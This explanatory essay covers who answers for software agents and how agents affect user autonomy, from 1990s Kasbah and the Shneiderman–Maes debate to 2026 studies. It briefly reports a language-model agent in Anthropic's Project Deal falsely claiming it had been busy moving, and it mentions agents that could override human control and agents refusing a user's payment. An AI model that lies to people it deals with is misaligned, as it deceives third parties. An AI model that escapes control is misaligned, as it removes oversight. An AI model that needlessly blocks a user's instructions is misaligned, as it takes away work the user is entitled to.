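# Responsibility and User Autonomy When Software Agents Act on a Person's Behalf

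## What does it mean for software to act on a person's behalf?

A software agent is a program that works on a task for a person without waiting for instructions at each step. Researchers began building agents for ordinary computer users in the early 1990s. One sorted email, another looked ahead through web pages for things its user might like, and another haggled over second-hand goods. Many of today's agents run on language models, which are programs that have learned to read and write ordinary language from vast amounts of text. These agents shop, write software and operate websites. Early and recent agents have raised similar questions about who is responsible for what an agent does and whether its user is still in charge of their own affairs. The questions are connected because holding users responsible for their agents assumes that they know roughly what the agents are doing and can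 stop them, and it may be unfair if they don't or can't.

*Intelligent Agents* (Stalder, 2000) starts from the dictionary definition of an agent as someone with authority to stand in for another person. It gives the examples of a neighbour who holds a house key to water the plants and a secretary who decides which calls to put through. Computer scientists have never agreed on what a program must do to count as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' current definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Only OpenAI's definition mentions the person the system serves. The question of who answers for someone else's software arises only when there is such a person, so delegation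 is the place to start.

### Selling a CD through Kasbah

In Shneiderman and Maes's *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debates Ben Shneiderman, who doubted that people should hand control to agents. She describes Kasbah, an online marketplace in which agents bought and sold for their users. In her example, a seller tells an agent to sell a copy of U2's *The Joshua Tree* within two months, starting at $12 and accepting no less than $9. The seller also tells it to be "really tough" and hold its price until the time has nearly run out.

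Chavez's thesis *Kasbah* (1997) shows what happened to those instructions inside the program that Anthony Chavez, Maes's student, had written. The seller filled in a desired price, a lowest acceptable price, a deadline and one of three pricing strategies. From these the agent computed the least it would accept at any moment. For the CD, counting two months as 60 days, the formula comes to

P(t) = 12 − 3 × (t/60)^N

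where t is the number of days since the seller created the agent, 3 is the gap in dollars between the opening price and the floor, and N is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strategy. Maes's tough seller wants N = 3.

| Strategy | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 45 | Day 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxious (N = 1) | $11.25 | $10.50 | $9.75 | $9.00 |
| Cool-headed (N = 2) | $11.81 | $11.25 | $10.31 | $9.00 |
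| Frugal (N = 3) | $11.95 | $11.63 | $10.73 | $9.00 |

The seller decided what to sell, how to describe it, the starting and minimum prices, how fast the price fell and when to give up. The agent chose which buyers to approach, which one to sell to, on which day and at what price above the minimum, and it closed the deal without checking with the seller. A buyer's agent did send its user a query, "Should I be negotiating?", when the item on offer only roughly matched the description, because a buyer who wanted one U2 album would be annoyed to get another. Chavez left the query out of selling agents, reasoning that sellers don't much care who buys. Once two agents made a deal, each user got a message with the other's contact details, the agents shut down, and the two people arranged the exchange themselves.

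During the two months, status reports showed the seller the agent's current price and the prices of rival sellers, and the seller could change any setting or delete the agent.

### Four marks of an agent

Maes identified four features that set agents apart from other software of the time. An agent is personalised and holds information about one user's habits, preferences and interests. It is proactive and can start something without a command. It is long-lived and keeps running while the user does other things. It is also adaptive and follows the user's interests as they change. MIT News, by contrast, described ordinary computer use in the 1990s as an almost one-to-one match between clicks and tasks, which became unwieldy as the tasks multiplied.

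The CD agent only partly meets Maes's own test. It is long-lived, and it is proactive in that it seeks out buyers. But it is personal only in carrying the numbers the seller typed in, and it does not adapt, because its price depends only on the date. Chavez contrasted it with Maxims, an email agent from the same laboratory that watched how its user handled messages and based its recommendations on that. Kasbah and Maxims both involve delegation, and the MIT Media Lab described its group's subject as systems "to which one can delegate tasks". Maes told the website Edge that the word "agent" was partly a warning that whoever takes on a task, whether a program or an estate agent, may not do it exactly as you would have done.

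Agents built on language models differ from earlier ones mainly in the range of things they can do. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* (Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues) describes the version of Kasbah that the Media Lab tested with a crowd in October 1996. Kasbah's agents could send each other only two kinds of message: a question about the other agent's current price, and an offer to accept or refuse. The worst possible outcome for a seller was a sale at the floor price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gave much the same task to language models. Agents for 69 employees wrote their own advertisements, haggled in free conversation and closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, without sign-off from the people they represented. Two of the results could not have occurred in Kasbah under any settings. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already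 owned, and another, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, falsely said it had been busy moving into a new place.

### User, maker, deployer, third party

The user is the person the agent acts for. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, calls this person the principal. In the example, the user is the seller. The maker builds the agent and usually runs the computers it operates on. Kasbah's makers were Chavez and the Media Lab, and its agents never left the laboratory's own server, so the makers could have changed the code in the middle of a sale. This arrangement is now normal. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out that the developer chooses, maintains and may revise every feature a user deals with, so the user has a relationship with the developer as well as with the machine for as long as the service lasts.

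A deployer is an organisation that uses an agent in its own business. A record shop that used Kasbah's software to bargain with its customers would be a deployer, but the seller of a single CD has none. Third parties are everyone else affected by the agent's actions. The person who buys the CD is a third party to the seller's agent and also the user of another agent.

It is easy to see who did what when one student makes the software and one seller uses it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which one company trains a model, another adapts it on rented computers, and a bank or an individual uses it. No single party controls the whole chain. A rule that puts every duty on one party makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control, and this is at least as true for users as for companies.

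### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the tough CD agent lowers its price to $9.56 on day 56 and sells, and the next morning the seller learns that another buyer had been offering $11 all along. Something similar happened in a first test of Kasbah, in which about ten students and a faculty member traded playing cards for pretend money. Some of them noticed their agents closing deals while better ones were on offer. Chavez attributed this to an oversight in the negotiation code and corrected it in later versions. Whether the CD seller is responsible for the bad sale depends on what "responsible" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

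One way to be responsible for an outcome is to cause it. The seller's $9 floor was a cause, since a floor of $11 would have prevented the sale. So were the faulty code and the offer from the buyer who got the bargain. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces causes in a similar way, without first deciding which outcomes are good or bad. Such a list does not show that anyone is to blame. If the $11 buyer had never existed, the same floor and the same code would have produced the same sale, and the seller would have been content with it.

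Moral responsibility concerns who can fittingly be blamed or praised. The seller gave sensible instructions and could not see the code, so blaming the seller is hard to justify. Blaming Chavez is easier to justify, although a slip in a student's prototype deserves little blame. The buyer did nothing wrong. But if the code had worked and the seller had typed 9 instead of the intended 11, only the seller would be to blame. The same person using the same agent can be blameless or at fault, depending on what they knew and could have checked.

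Accountability means being obliged to explain what happened and to face the consequences. It can fall on people who are not to blame. A seller who wants to back out owes the buyer some explanation, even though the flaw was in somebody else's code. Chavez explained that flaw in the thesis, which is a modest form of accountability. Explanations also need evidence, so *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) asks developers for audit trails and interaction logs. It also insists that humans must never pass accountability to the AI. In the CD case, nobody could show that the $11 buyer existed without a record of the offers. Such records are easy to neglect. After the October 1996 trial, the researchers wanted to know how long each agent had taken to make its deal, but found that they had not collected the data properly.

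Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm. The seller who regretted the CD deal had no such duty, because Chavez told users that they had no legal obligation to honour what their agents agreed. Chavez compared this to newspaper classifieds, where a person who agrees to buy and then backs out leaves the other side angry and without recourse. The seller could therefore have refused to hand over the disc, leaving the buyer to bear the loss. Liability can also fall on someone who did nothing wrong. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives the old example of a person who keeps a wild animal and must pay for the damage it does, however careful they were. Lawyers call this strict liability. Employers likewise pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a proposal by the legal scholar Lior to treat AI agents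 like employees in this respect, along with a suggestion that one agent may have several principals who share the cost.

Chavez saw that Kasbah's answer was a stopgap, and asked how far handing over a task implies accepting responsibility for what the agent then does. Chavez also asked whether a user could refuse a deal because the agent "didn't work the way I expected it to", or because it did not work as promised. Chavez put these excuses together, but they are different. If the agent did not work as promised, that suggests its maker is responsible. If it merely surprised the user, it may have done just what the instructions implied, and the user's case is weaker unless the maker could have foreseen the misunderstanding and did nothing about it. Stalder thought it misleading to speak of delegating responsibility at all. On Stalder's account, the user authorises the program to act "while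 being willing to remain personally responsible". That describes what a conscientious user accepts. It is harder to say whether it is fair to impose the same responsibility on users who cannot see what the agent is doing, and the answer depends partly on how much control they have.

### The agent's autonomy and the user's

"Autonomy" has two senses here, which are easily confused. Agent autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person directing or approving each step. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design choice and grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They distinguish it from the range of actions the agent can take. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has a narrow range and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask the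 user has a wide range and low autonomy. The CD agent, like the calculator program, has a narrow range and high autonomy.

User autonomy is a person's ability to act on their own decisions, reasons and goals, a notion that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum analysed in connection with software agents in the 1990s. An agent can gain independence without the user losing autonomy. Chavez's thesis on Kasbah gives the example of Mike, a poor graduate student who would like to sell a Prince album and buy Mahler's Fourth Symphony with the proceeds, but has no time to find a buyer. An agent that haggles unattended lets Mike do something he had already decided he wanted to do. If it asked him before every offer, he would be back to haggling and would probably give up. In the Shneiderman and Maes debate, Maes made the same point about cars, saying that even with a perfect interface for repairing the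 engine, she would rather pay a mechanic and spend the time learning about other things.

But an agent can also reduce the user's choices by doing more. Maes told Edge about two versions of a personalised newspaper her group had built. In the first, the agent chose articles based on past reading and the user saw only those, so over time the selection could narrow to a single type of story. In the second, the agent kept the whole paper and highlighted the articles it predicted the reader would want, so the reader could still come across something new. Both versions used the same information about the reader, but in the first the agent also decided what the reader would never see, and nothing prompted the reader to object.

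For this reason, a general claim about risk does not settle how an agent affects its user's autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) attributes to Mitchell and colleagues the claim that risks to people rise steadily with an agent's autonomy. They may well be right, but Mike is better able to do what he wants even though he runs some risk of a poor price.

It matters a great deal whether users can predict what an agent will do. The Kasbah team kept its agents simple because early tests suggested that people were uneasy about delegating to a program with complex behaviour. Even so, in the October 1996 trial, where 171 symposium guests created 625 agents, a few people overspent because they had misread their agents' tactics. This was a gentle test, since the money was pretend and the agents had only three strategies. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in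 which people hesitated to give an agent any instruction at all because they could not tell how far it would go.

Instructions also have less effect than they used to. In Kasbah, "tough" meant N = 3, and the seller could have calculated the asking price for any day by hand. In Project Deal, some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on the prices they got after adjusting for those sellers' higher initial asking prices. The choice of model mattered more. One agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while an agent running on a weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. People with the weaker model rated their deals just as fair as other participants did, so they had no reason to step in. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic's staff, and the company does not recommend running agents without sign-off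 in real life.

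## Who did researchers in the 1990s say should answer for an agent?

One Saturday evening, an energy management system turned off the lights on a father and his six-year-old daughter in an Apple office building. It was set to do this at hours when people weren't likely to be there. The girl asked who had turned out the lights, and her father said the computer had. After a pause, she asked whether he had done it, and he said no. When somebody switched the lights back on by hand, she told him to make the computer turn them off again. He answered, with some irony, that it would in a few minutes.

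Erickson overheard this conversation while working at Apple and describes it in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*. The girl believed that people start things and computers don't, and she still believed her father was in charge after he denied it. She was wrong about her father, but it was reasonable to look for a person, since someone had written the rule about the lights and someone had chosen to install it. Researchers who argued about software agents in the 1990s mostly agreed with her that a human must answer for what a computer does, but they disagreed about which human and what that person needs to know first.

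### Shneiderman's case for control

Ben Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for programs in which people see the things they are working on, act on them by pointing, and can quickly reverse what they did. His laboratory's FilmFinder showed films as coloured marks on a chart. Dragging a slider for running time removed the long films within a tenth of a second. Someone who works this way can see what they have done, so it seems fair to hold them to it. Shneiderman, in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, and in the debates with Pattie Maes, argued that agents put this at risk. The argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

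1. Users can answer for what a program does only if they can predict and control it.
2. Agents act on guesses about what their users want, and their designers rarely let users monitor them, so users can't predict or control them well.
3. Talk of intelligent, autonomous agents makes the computer look like the responsible party, although programmers or operators cause every computer failure.
4. So designers should keep users in control, and people should name the programmers or operators behind a failure.

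The first premise, that responsibility requires control, is stronger than anything Shneiderman said in the debate. He told the audience that a good visual overview gives users the feeling of being in control, and "therefore they can be responsible for the decisions they make". That makes control sufficient for responsibility, but not necessary. There is a good reason to accept the stronger claim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains, it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident they could not have avoided or had no control over. However, a feeling of control is not enough, because a user who wrongly feels in charge of a program has been misled, and that is a reason to blame the designer.

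Shneiderman objected to automation that surprises people, not to automation as such. He gave the example of pilots who switch off automatic systems when they aren't sure what the systems will do. A car's engine adjusts itself to temperature and fuel mixture, but the driver who turns the key knows what will happen. Shneiderman also complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include the supervision of agents among its topics.

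Erickson describes a case that both supports and complicates the second premise. DowQuest, a commercial news search service, let people type questions in plain English. It appeared to understand them, but it only dropped the common words and matched the rest statistically. Users could then pick a good article and ask for more like it. The new list usually began with the article they had picked, because an article is most similar to itself, and some users concluded that nothing else was available and stopped reading. They had given every command themselves and still could not predict the result. Erickson did not think showing them the algorithm would have helped, because it was too complex to explain usefully. Control over each step is therefore not enough if the user misunderstands what the program does.

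### Maes's replies

Maes accepted that users should answer for their agents because the software runs on their behalf and they have handed it the task. She did not see why the problem was "specific to agents as opposed to software in general".

Maes and Shneiderman both wanted users to take responsibility, but for different reasons. Shneiderman held that users can answer for what they control, while Maes held that they should answer for what they delegate. This difference has no practical effect as long as users can follow what their agents are doing. But if a user delegates a task and then cannot see what happens, the user is still responsible under Maes's reasoning, though not under Shneiderman's.

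Maes also denied that using an agent means giving up all control. She didn't mind leaving the details to someone else if the job came out more or less right and saved her a lot of time. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, she replied that she had been working on a completely different kind of application, where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does no great harm. She chose such tasks because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing.

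That is a sensible way to choose projects, but it weakens her claim about responsibility. It is easy to accept responsibility for a bad reading suggestion because it does little harm. Agents that spend money or work on other people's computers are a harder test, and they may harm someone who never agreed to the delegation.

Maes put conditions on delegation. Users must be able to understand what the agent does and its limits, and they must be able to take back control or bypass the agent altogether. Shneiderman liked her closing slide so much that he said he might have written it himself. But only the agent's maker can meet these conditions. If the maker fails to, it is no longer clear why the user should answer for the result, and neither Maes nor Shneiderman pursued this in the debate.

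Shneiderman came closer to the question afterwards, in a note he added to the published debate. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was some sort of agent. While they were speaking, Alan Wexelblat was taking pictures with that camera, and most came out blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat didn't know this and pointed it at the stage in general, so it focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman accepted part of the responsibility because he hadn't instructed Wexelblat properly. He thought Wexelblat might also be partly responsible as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer too, for a design that gave too little feedback.

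This division is more useful than the slogan that programmers or operators cause every failure, because it covers Shneiderman, who was neither but had lent out the camera without explaining it. Each party's share of responsibility also depends on the others'. If the viewfinder had shown clearly what was in focus, the manufacturer would have been less responsible and Wexelblat more so. As it was, nobody noticed the mistake until Shneiderman went through the slides, too late to retake the pictures.

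### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The three people involved with the camera could easily have talked to one another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computer systems in general had made it much harder to get anyone to answer for harm. She identified four barriers to accountability, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains.

The first is the problem of many hands. Teams build software with code from other teams, and their clients use it in ways they never planned. Nissenbaum drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of fault, which requires that a person's act caused the harm, that the act was faulty, and that the harm was of the kind the fault made likely. With software, the programmer who made the mistake is typically not the user whose action set off the harm. Suppose a Kasbah agent sold a CD too cheaply because of an error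 in its code. The programmer would have made the error, but the seller would have started the agent. If we look for one person who meets all the conditions, we may find nobody. Part of the trouble is looking for only one person, since, as the encyclopedia quotes John Ladd, one person's being responsible doesn't mean that others aren't. Shneiderman dealt with the camera in the same way.

Bugs are another barrier. People expect software to contain errors, and there are no clear standards for telling a careless error from an unavoidable one, so they tend to excuse them all. This protects makers in particular.

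People can also blame the computer, which is often the most immediate cause of the harm and may be doing a job that a person used to do and answer for. Once they have blamed the computer, they see no need to investigate the humans. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) call this "computer as scapegoat".

Finally, there is ownership without liability, where companies claim ownership rights over their software without accepting the responsibility that usually goes with owning and selling a product.

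Nissenbaum was writing about computing in general, but the barriers also matter for anyone who hands a task to an agent. If the maker can point to the size of the team, the inevitability of bugs or the terms of sale, the user is the easiest person to hold responsible. According to the encyclopedia entry, users may bear the brunt of the harm when makers' liability is unsettled. Maes's view that users should answer for their agents therefore needs some account of what the makers answer for, or users may end up with the whole burden by default.

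Nissenbaum proposed presuming that somebody is accountable for a malfunction unless careful consideration shows that it was no one's fault. She also wanted to separate accountability from the duty to compensate. A company that pays a victim but never explains the error has not been accountable, and other users of the same program remain at risk.

### Do people really blame the computer?

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) put this question to 29 male computer science undergraduates at a Californian university, who might be expected to understand computers better than most people. Each interview lasted an hour and a half. The researchers tried to interview as many women as men, but too few were enrolled. Of the students, 79% thought that computers could make decisions, 45% thought that they could have intentions, and 83% thought that they could do at least one of the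 two.

The students then judged two stories. In one, a computer error gave a cancer patient too much radiation. In the other, a computer that rated job seekers wrongly rejected a qualified worker. Friedman and Millett varied the human involvement in each story, using either no human, a person with little authority or expertise (such as a hospital orderly), or an expert in charge (such as the attending physician). On average 21% of the students, about six people, consistently blamed the computer. The level of human involvement did not significantly affect whether students blamed it.

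When the students blamed the computer, 96% of their reasons were that it had taken part in the events leading to the harm. When they blamed people, 80% of their reasons were that someone had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. So most of the "blame" for the computer amounted to calling it a cause, which is true and doesn't excuse any human. The study gives only limited support to Shneiderman's worry that people mistake the machine for the responsible party, and it did not test whether calling a program an agent makes people more likely to blame it.

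Even so, Friedman and Millett found the result troubling enough to advise designers to build systems that make clear a human is responsible for the consequences of using them. In their interviews, when students declined to blame the people in the stories, 41% of the reasons they gave were that the person had deferred to an authority, perhaps out of habit or because the authority had more power or knowledge. A user who defers to an agent because it seems more knowledgeable could make the same excuse.

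### Safeguards and lawsuits

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist known for his work on design, thought the main difficulties with agents would be social rather than technical, but in *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997) he asked for both technical and social safeguards. He said makers should build systems that are actually under control and reassure users that they are. Users should be able to find out what an agent has done, trace the sequence of its actions and undo any they object to. The agent should take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission. Norman expected people to want full reports at first and to find them annoying once they trusted the agent, though they would still want to be able to check, as people do with bank records.

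Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build all this. Erickson had explained why the undo part is hard. An undo command works well when the user has just done something and regrets it. When a program acts on its own, the user may not notice for some time, and by then the clues to what happened may be gone. The user and the program may also describe the same event differently. Someone who wants the fourth-floor lights back on may not realise that the action to undo is listed as shutting down a power subsystem.

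Heckman and Wobbrock (1999), in *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design*, warned makers that failures like these could lead to lawsuits. In one of their scenarios, a consultant sends agents across the network to gather information about clients' servers before starting work. One agent damages a client's system, and the client sues the consultant, who claims to have had no control over what happened and blames the agent's developers.

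The consultant would be unwise to rely on that, because according to Heckman and Wobbrock, courts had not accepted "my agent did it" as a defence. They quote the writer Steven Miller's explanation that microchips are "too dumb to do anything except follow instructions". This fits Kasbah's agents, which followed a pricing formula, better than it fits the language-model agent that bought its user a second copy of his own snowboard. Heckman and Wobbrock therefore expected users to blame the makers instead, and thought that an agent's independence would help the users' case, because they were not directly in control when the damage happened.

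Under US law in 1999, an injured party suing for negligence had to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The maker could reduce or defeat the claim by showing that the injured party was also careless. If a user ignored a written warning and was 90% at fault, some states would let the user recover 10% of the damages from the maker, while others would allow nothing.

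Agents cause the most trouble over foreseeability. Two copies of a program that learns from its users may start out identical but later behave quite differently. Heckman and Wobbrock thought this might excuse a maker who could not reasonably have predicted how a particular copy would behave. But the user has little control over how the agent learns either. If neither could foresee a harm, negligence law would leave the loss with the victim.

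Some of Heckman and Wobbrock's advice to makers resembles Shneiderman's. Agents should make decisions only under clear standards, such as shutting off the power above 120 km/h, not fuzzy ones, such as buying a fabric if it will look attractive. Agents should also work slowly enough for a human to supervise, and users should be able to understand what an agent can do and how it will decide. Where users lack that understanding, Heckman and Wobbrock expected the law to hold the maker responsible. This prediction about courts is close to Shneiderman's first premise.

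Shneiderman feared that human-like agents would undermine users' sense of responsibility. Heckman and Wobbrock, in effect, disagreed. They imagined Stockbroker Stanley, an on-screen financier in a fine suit whose abysmal advice loses thousands of people their money. Since nobody can sue Stanley for passing himself off as an expert, they thought the customers would probably sue his designer for misleading them. A human face might confuse users about who is responsible and still make the maker's legal position worse.

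### Are agents a special case?

There are good arguments for Maes's claim that agents raise no problem of their own. Nissenbaum found her four barriers in ordinary computing, and the systems in Friedman and Millett's stories were a radiation machine and a program for rating job seekers. People who use a spreadsheet can't inspect its code either, and they still have to answer for a tax return they worked out with it. Unattended machines are not new, as the lights at Apple show. If the only objection to agents is that their users didn't write them and can't see inside them, it applies to nearly all software.

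Heckman and Wobbrock reply that ordinary software acts when the user gives a command, so damage is often easy to trace to a user's mistake. The person using the spreadsheet can check the figures before sending off the return. An agent keeps working while the user is elsewhere, and its surroundings change without the user's knowledge. It may be running on a stranger's computer, with no way for the user to call it back. Other software can have any of these features, but agents often combine them all, and each one removes a chance to notice a mistake and stop it.

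Maes was right that users are responsible for all software for the same reason, which is that they chose to run it for their own purposes. How much it is fair to ask of them depends on how much chance they had to understand the agent and intervene, and this varies a great deal between agents. The seller in Maes's example could look up the CD's asking price every day and delete the agent at any time. Heckman and Wobbrock's consultant could fairly be held responsible for choosing the agent and sending it to a client's server, but might have had no way of knowing what it was doing there.

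## How can an agent support or undermine its user's autonomy?

Heckman and Wobbrock's consultant would have lost control of their own work even if the agent had damaged nothing on the client's server. Friedman and Nissenbaum had this kind of loss in mind when they wrote about user autonomy, the ability to act on one's own decisions, reasons and goals.

*User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996), which invited researchers to a workshop on the subject, gives the example of a colleague, called Jim, who had put video-conferencing equipment in his office. After a very successful first call, he realised that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch, so he couldn't tell whether anyone was still watching or listening. He attached an index card to the camera, which he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone.

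Jim's equipment did its main job well, so a performance test would have missed his complaint. Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997) proposes user autonomy as an essential addition to the criteria researchers already used to judge agents: competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust. An agent can be quick, accurate and reliable at something its user would never have chosen to do. Users' trust doesn't show that an agent respects their autonomy either, since people can trust an agent that is making decisions they would rather make themselves.

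More recent philosophers hold that autonomy requires more than a lack of interference. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, note that even a robot vacuum cleaner can operate without outside control. They say human autonomy also involves weighing reasons and being able to refuse an impulse. A person who accepts whatever an agent suggests, without forming a view of their own, therefore lacks autonomy in that matter even if all the controls are available to them.

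### Capability, complexity, knowledge and misrepresentation

The workshop used a list of four aspects of a computer system that affect its user's autonomy. *How does HCI Understand Human Autonomy and Agency?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on human-computer interaction (HCI), credits the workshop with leading to value sensitive design, a method for taking human values into account throughout the design of technology.

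The first aspect is capability. In the organisers' example, which resembled Jim's, a workstation from a leading American company had no simple switch for its microphone, so people on a video call could not easily get a moment of privacy. Laitinen and Sahlgren mention a present-day example, a phone that fails to recognise its owner's face and won't unlock. With agents, the user's most important capability is probably being able to stop them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that agents with complete freedom to write and run their own code could override human control. An off switch might not stop an agent that could do this.

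Complexity undermines autonomy when a system can do what the user wants but is too hard to operate. The workshop's organisers had in mind long sequences of key presses and intricate calculations. They accepted that some systems need more training than others, but considered a system too complex if it needed more training than the user finds reasonable. That standard is awkward for current agents because giving users more control also gives them more decisions to make. For example, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, recommends letting users decide how freely the agent may act in each kind of task, instead of choosing one setting for everything. The workshop's remedy for complexity was to start with a small set of powerful functions and hide the others until the user needs them. In practice, the maker then settles many of these decisions by choosing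 the default settings.

Users sometimes also need to know how a system works to use it as they wish. A mail filter might do an excellent job and still leave its user wondering why it deleted certain messages. Some researchers had built agents that explained a recommendation by pointing to an earlier, similar case. The organisers welcomed this but thought it fell short, because users still couldn't see the rule or check that it matched their own principles. One participant gave an example of how hidden workings also make mistakes harder to repair. Installer programs on the Macintosh added new files, and sometimes moved or deleted old ones, without identifying them. This was convenient, but if something went wrong, it was extremely difficult to undo the installation completely.

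A mail agent built on a language model can give a fluent reason for deleting a message, but that reason is more text from the same model and may not describe what led to the deletion. The maker usually has no list of rules to publish either. Demanding that users understand the model completely would be unreasonable. Laitinen and Sahlgren discuss a more practical standard from Rubel and colleagues, under which a person has a claim to information about a system if the system restricts what they can do and the information would ease the restriction. Someone whose filter has deleted a job offer needs to know which messages it has been deleting and how to get them back.

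The fourth aspect is misrepresentation. The organisers' example was text on a software package that gave buyers false expectations. Today, an advertisement in which an agent books a whole holiday at the first attempt would also mislead people if the agent usually needs several attempts. People can also form false expectations without anyone lying to them. Many assume that a program that recognises spoken words also understands what they mean. Users may also misjudge how much autonomy they have. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, distinguishes between systems that remove people from important decisions and systems that manipulate people's sense of their own autonomy.

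### Why control over every detail isn't the aim

The workshop's definition describes an autonomous person as one who sets goals and decides how to reach them. Delegation can fit this definition even though the agent chooses many of the means, because handing a task to someone else is itself a way of reaching a goal. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that the decision to delegate can be an autonomous act, provided that it is deliberate and nobody has coerced or manipulated the person into it. Delegating may even increase the person's autonomy, as it would for Mike, the student with no time to haggle over his Prince album. People need to keep the power "to decide which decisions to take", a phrase Laitinen and Sahlgren quote.

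How much a loss of control matters depends on what the person loses control over. Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Having to stop at a red light interferes with what a driver is doing but hardly violates their autonomy, whereas restrictions on their religion would. Friedman, in *Agents of Value*, similarly held that designers must take account of what the people their agents act for consider important in life. By this standard, an agent that picks a plane seat without asking usually doesn't harm its user's autonomy, but one that picks the destination may.

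Two cases from the workshop show how people can reasonably give up some control. The company SOFTIMAGE designed its animation software with few constraints, which made it fast and flexible but liable to crash. Some animators were willing to put up with crashes in return for control, while others preferred to give up some control for a more reliable program. Either choice can be autonomous, depending on what the animator is trying to achieve. In the other case, Bay-Wei Chang built a programming environment in which objects moved around the screen by themselves to show how they were related. Sometimes they broke up an arrangement the user still wanted to see. Chang tried to reduce the problem by having objects move only after the user asked for something, such as a particular family tree of objects. The user still didn't control the path of each object, but had no reason to want to.

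Recent studies suggest that many people want something like Chang's arrangement. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants distinguished how much of the work an AI should do from who should make the important decisions. *Assistant or Actor?* found that students who regretted delegating objected more to actions they hadn't authorised than to incorrect results. This fits the idea that autonomy is a separate measure from competence, although one study of students can't show how common the attitude is.

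People do not want to delegate every practical task, though. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also valued doing some activities for their own sake. Someone who enjoys planning a holiday loses part of the pleasure if an agent plans it, even perfectly. Delegation can also weaken abilities. The philosopher John Danaher, whom Laitinen and Sahlgren discuss, thinks the seriousness of this loss depends on what the task means in a person's life and whether they might need to do it unaided. For most people, forgetting how to compare air fares matters little, but losing the habit of asking whether a trip is worth making would be more serious because it would affect many other decisions.

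*Self++* (2026) proposes that users always delegate explicitly and be able to withdraw or renegotiate the arrangement. Kasbah met this standard until an agent closed a deal, after which it was too late to renegotiate. An agent that can take irreversible actions therefore needs clear limits from the start.

### When a system may limit its user

The workshop participants valued autonomy but accepted that systems must sometimes restrict it. Their main example was safety, which includes protection against malicious users and well-meaning users with poor judgement. They also recognised that a larger goal can require giving up smaller freedoms. For example, a standard interface stops people arranging things as they like, but spares them from learning a new system every time they change computers.

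Workshop participant Mark Rosenstein described a prototype his group had built to teach US Navy students how to start a steam propulsion plant. Several sequences of steps would work, and students who explored them came to understand the problem well. But the clients wanted students to learn the official procedure and told the group, "There will be no free-form light-offs". They had good reasons. Crew members change often, a shared procedure helps them work together, and a fixed sequence is easier to follow under stress. But parts also break, and a sailor who knows only the procedure may then be stuck. The workshop concluded that the right amount of autonomy depends on the setting.

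Restricting people for their own good calls for more justification than stopping them from harming others. Laitinen and Sahlgren adopt four conditions for it: the person would otherwise face a substantial and preventable harm, interfering is very likely to prevent it, the benefits outweigh the risks, and no less restrictive measure would do. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay an invoice that looks fraudulent. The first three conditions may well hold, but the fourth favours a clear warning or a short delay over a refusal. Whoever designs the restriction should also be responsible for its effects. If the invoice is genuine and the user loses a contract because the agent refused to pay, it would be unfair to blame the user. An agent's makers also have an incentive to describe a restriction as a safety measure when it mainly benefits them.

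### Booking a trip in 2026

In an invented example, Rosa has an agent that can read her mail and pay with her card. She has a meeting in Lisbon on the 12th and asks the agent to book her a flight. The agent finds the invitation, looks at her past trips and buys a non-refundable ticket with a tight connection for €120. A direct, refundable flight would have cost €190. The next day the organiser writes to move the meeting to the 13th, and the agent files the message as low priority. Rosa sees the message too late to change her plans and loses the €120.

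We can assess the agent's capability by asking what Rosa could have told it to do. She might have wanted to forbid non-refundable tickets, or to keep it away from messages from her doctor. If she can only give it access to all her mail or none of it, she is in much the same position as Jim. Her workaround, like the felt bag, would be to paste in the relevant messages by hand.

Even if the agent has these settings, it can undermine Rosa's autonomy if they are too hard to find. If she has to search through several menus, the test is whether she would think the effort reasonable. She might spend an hour on the settings if the agent handled all her travel, but probably not for one flight.

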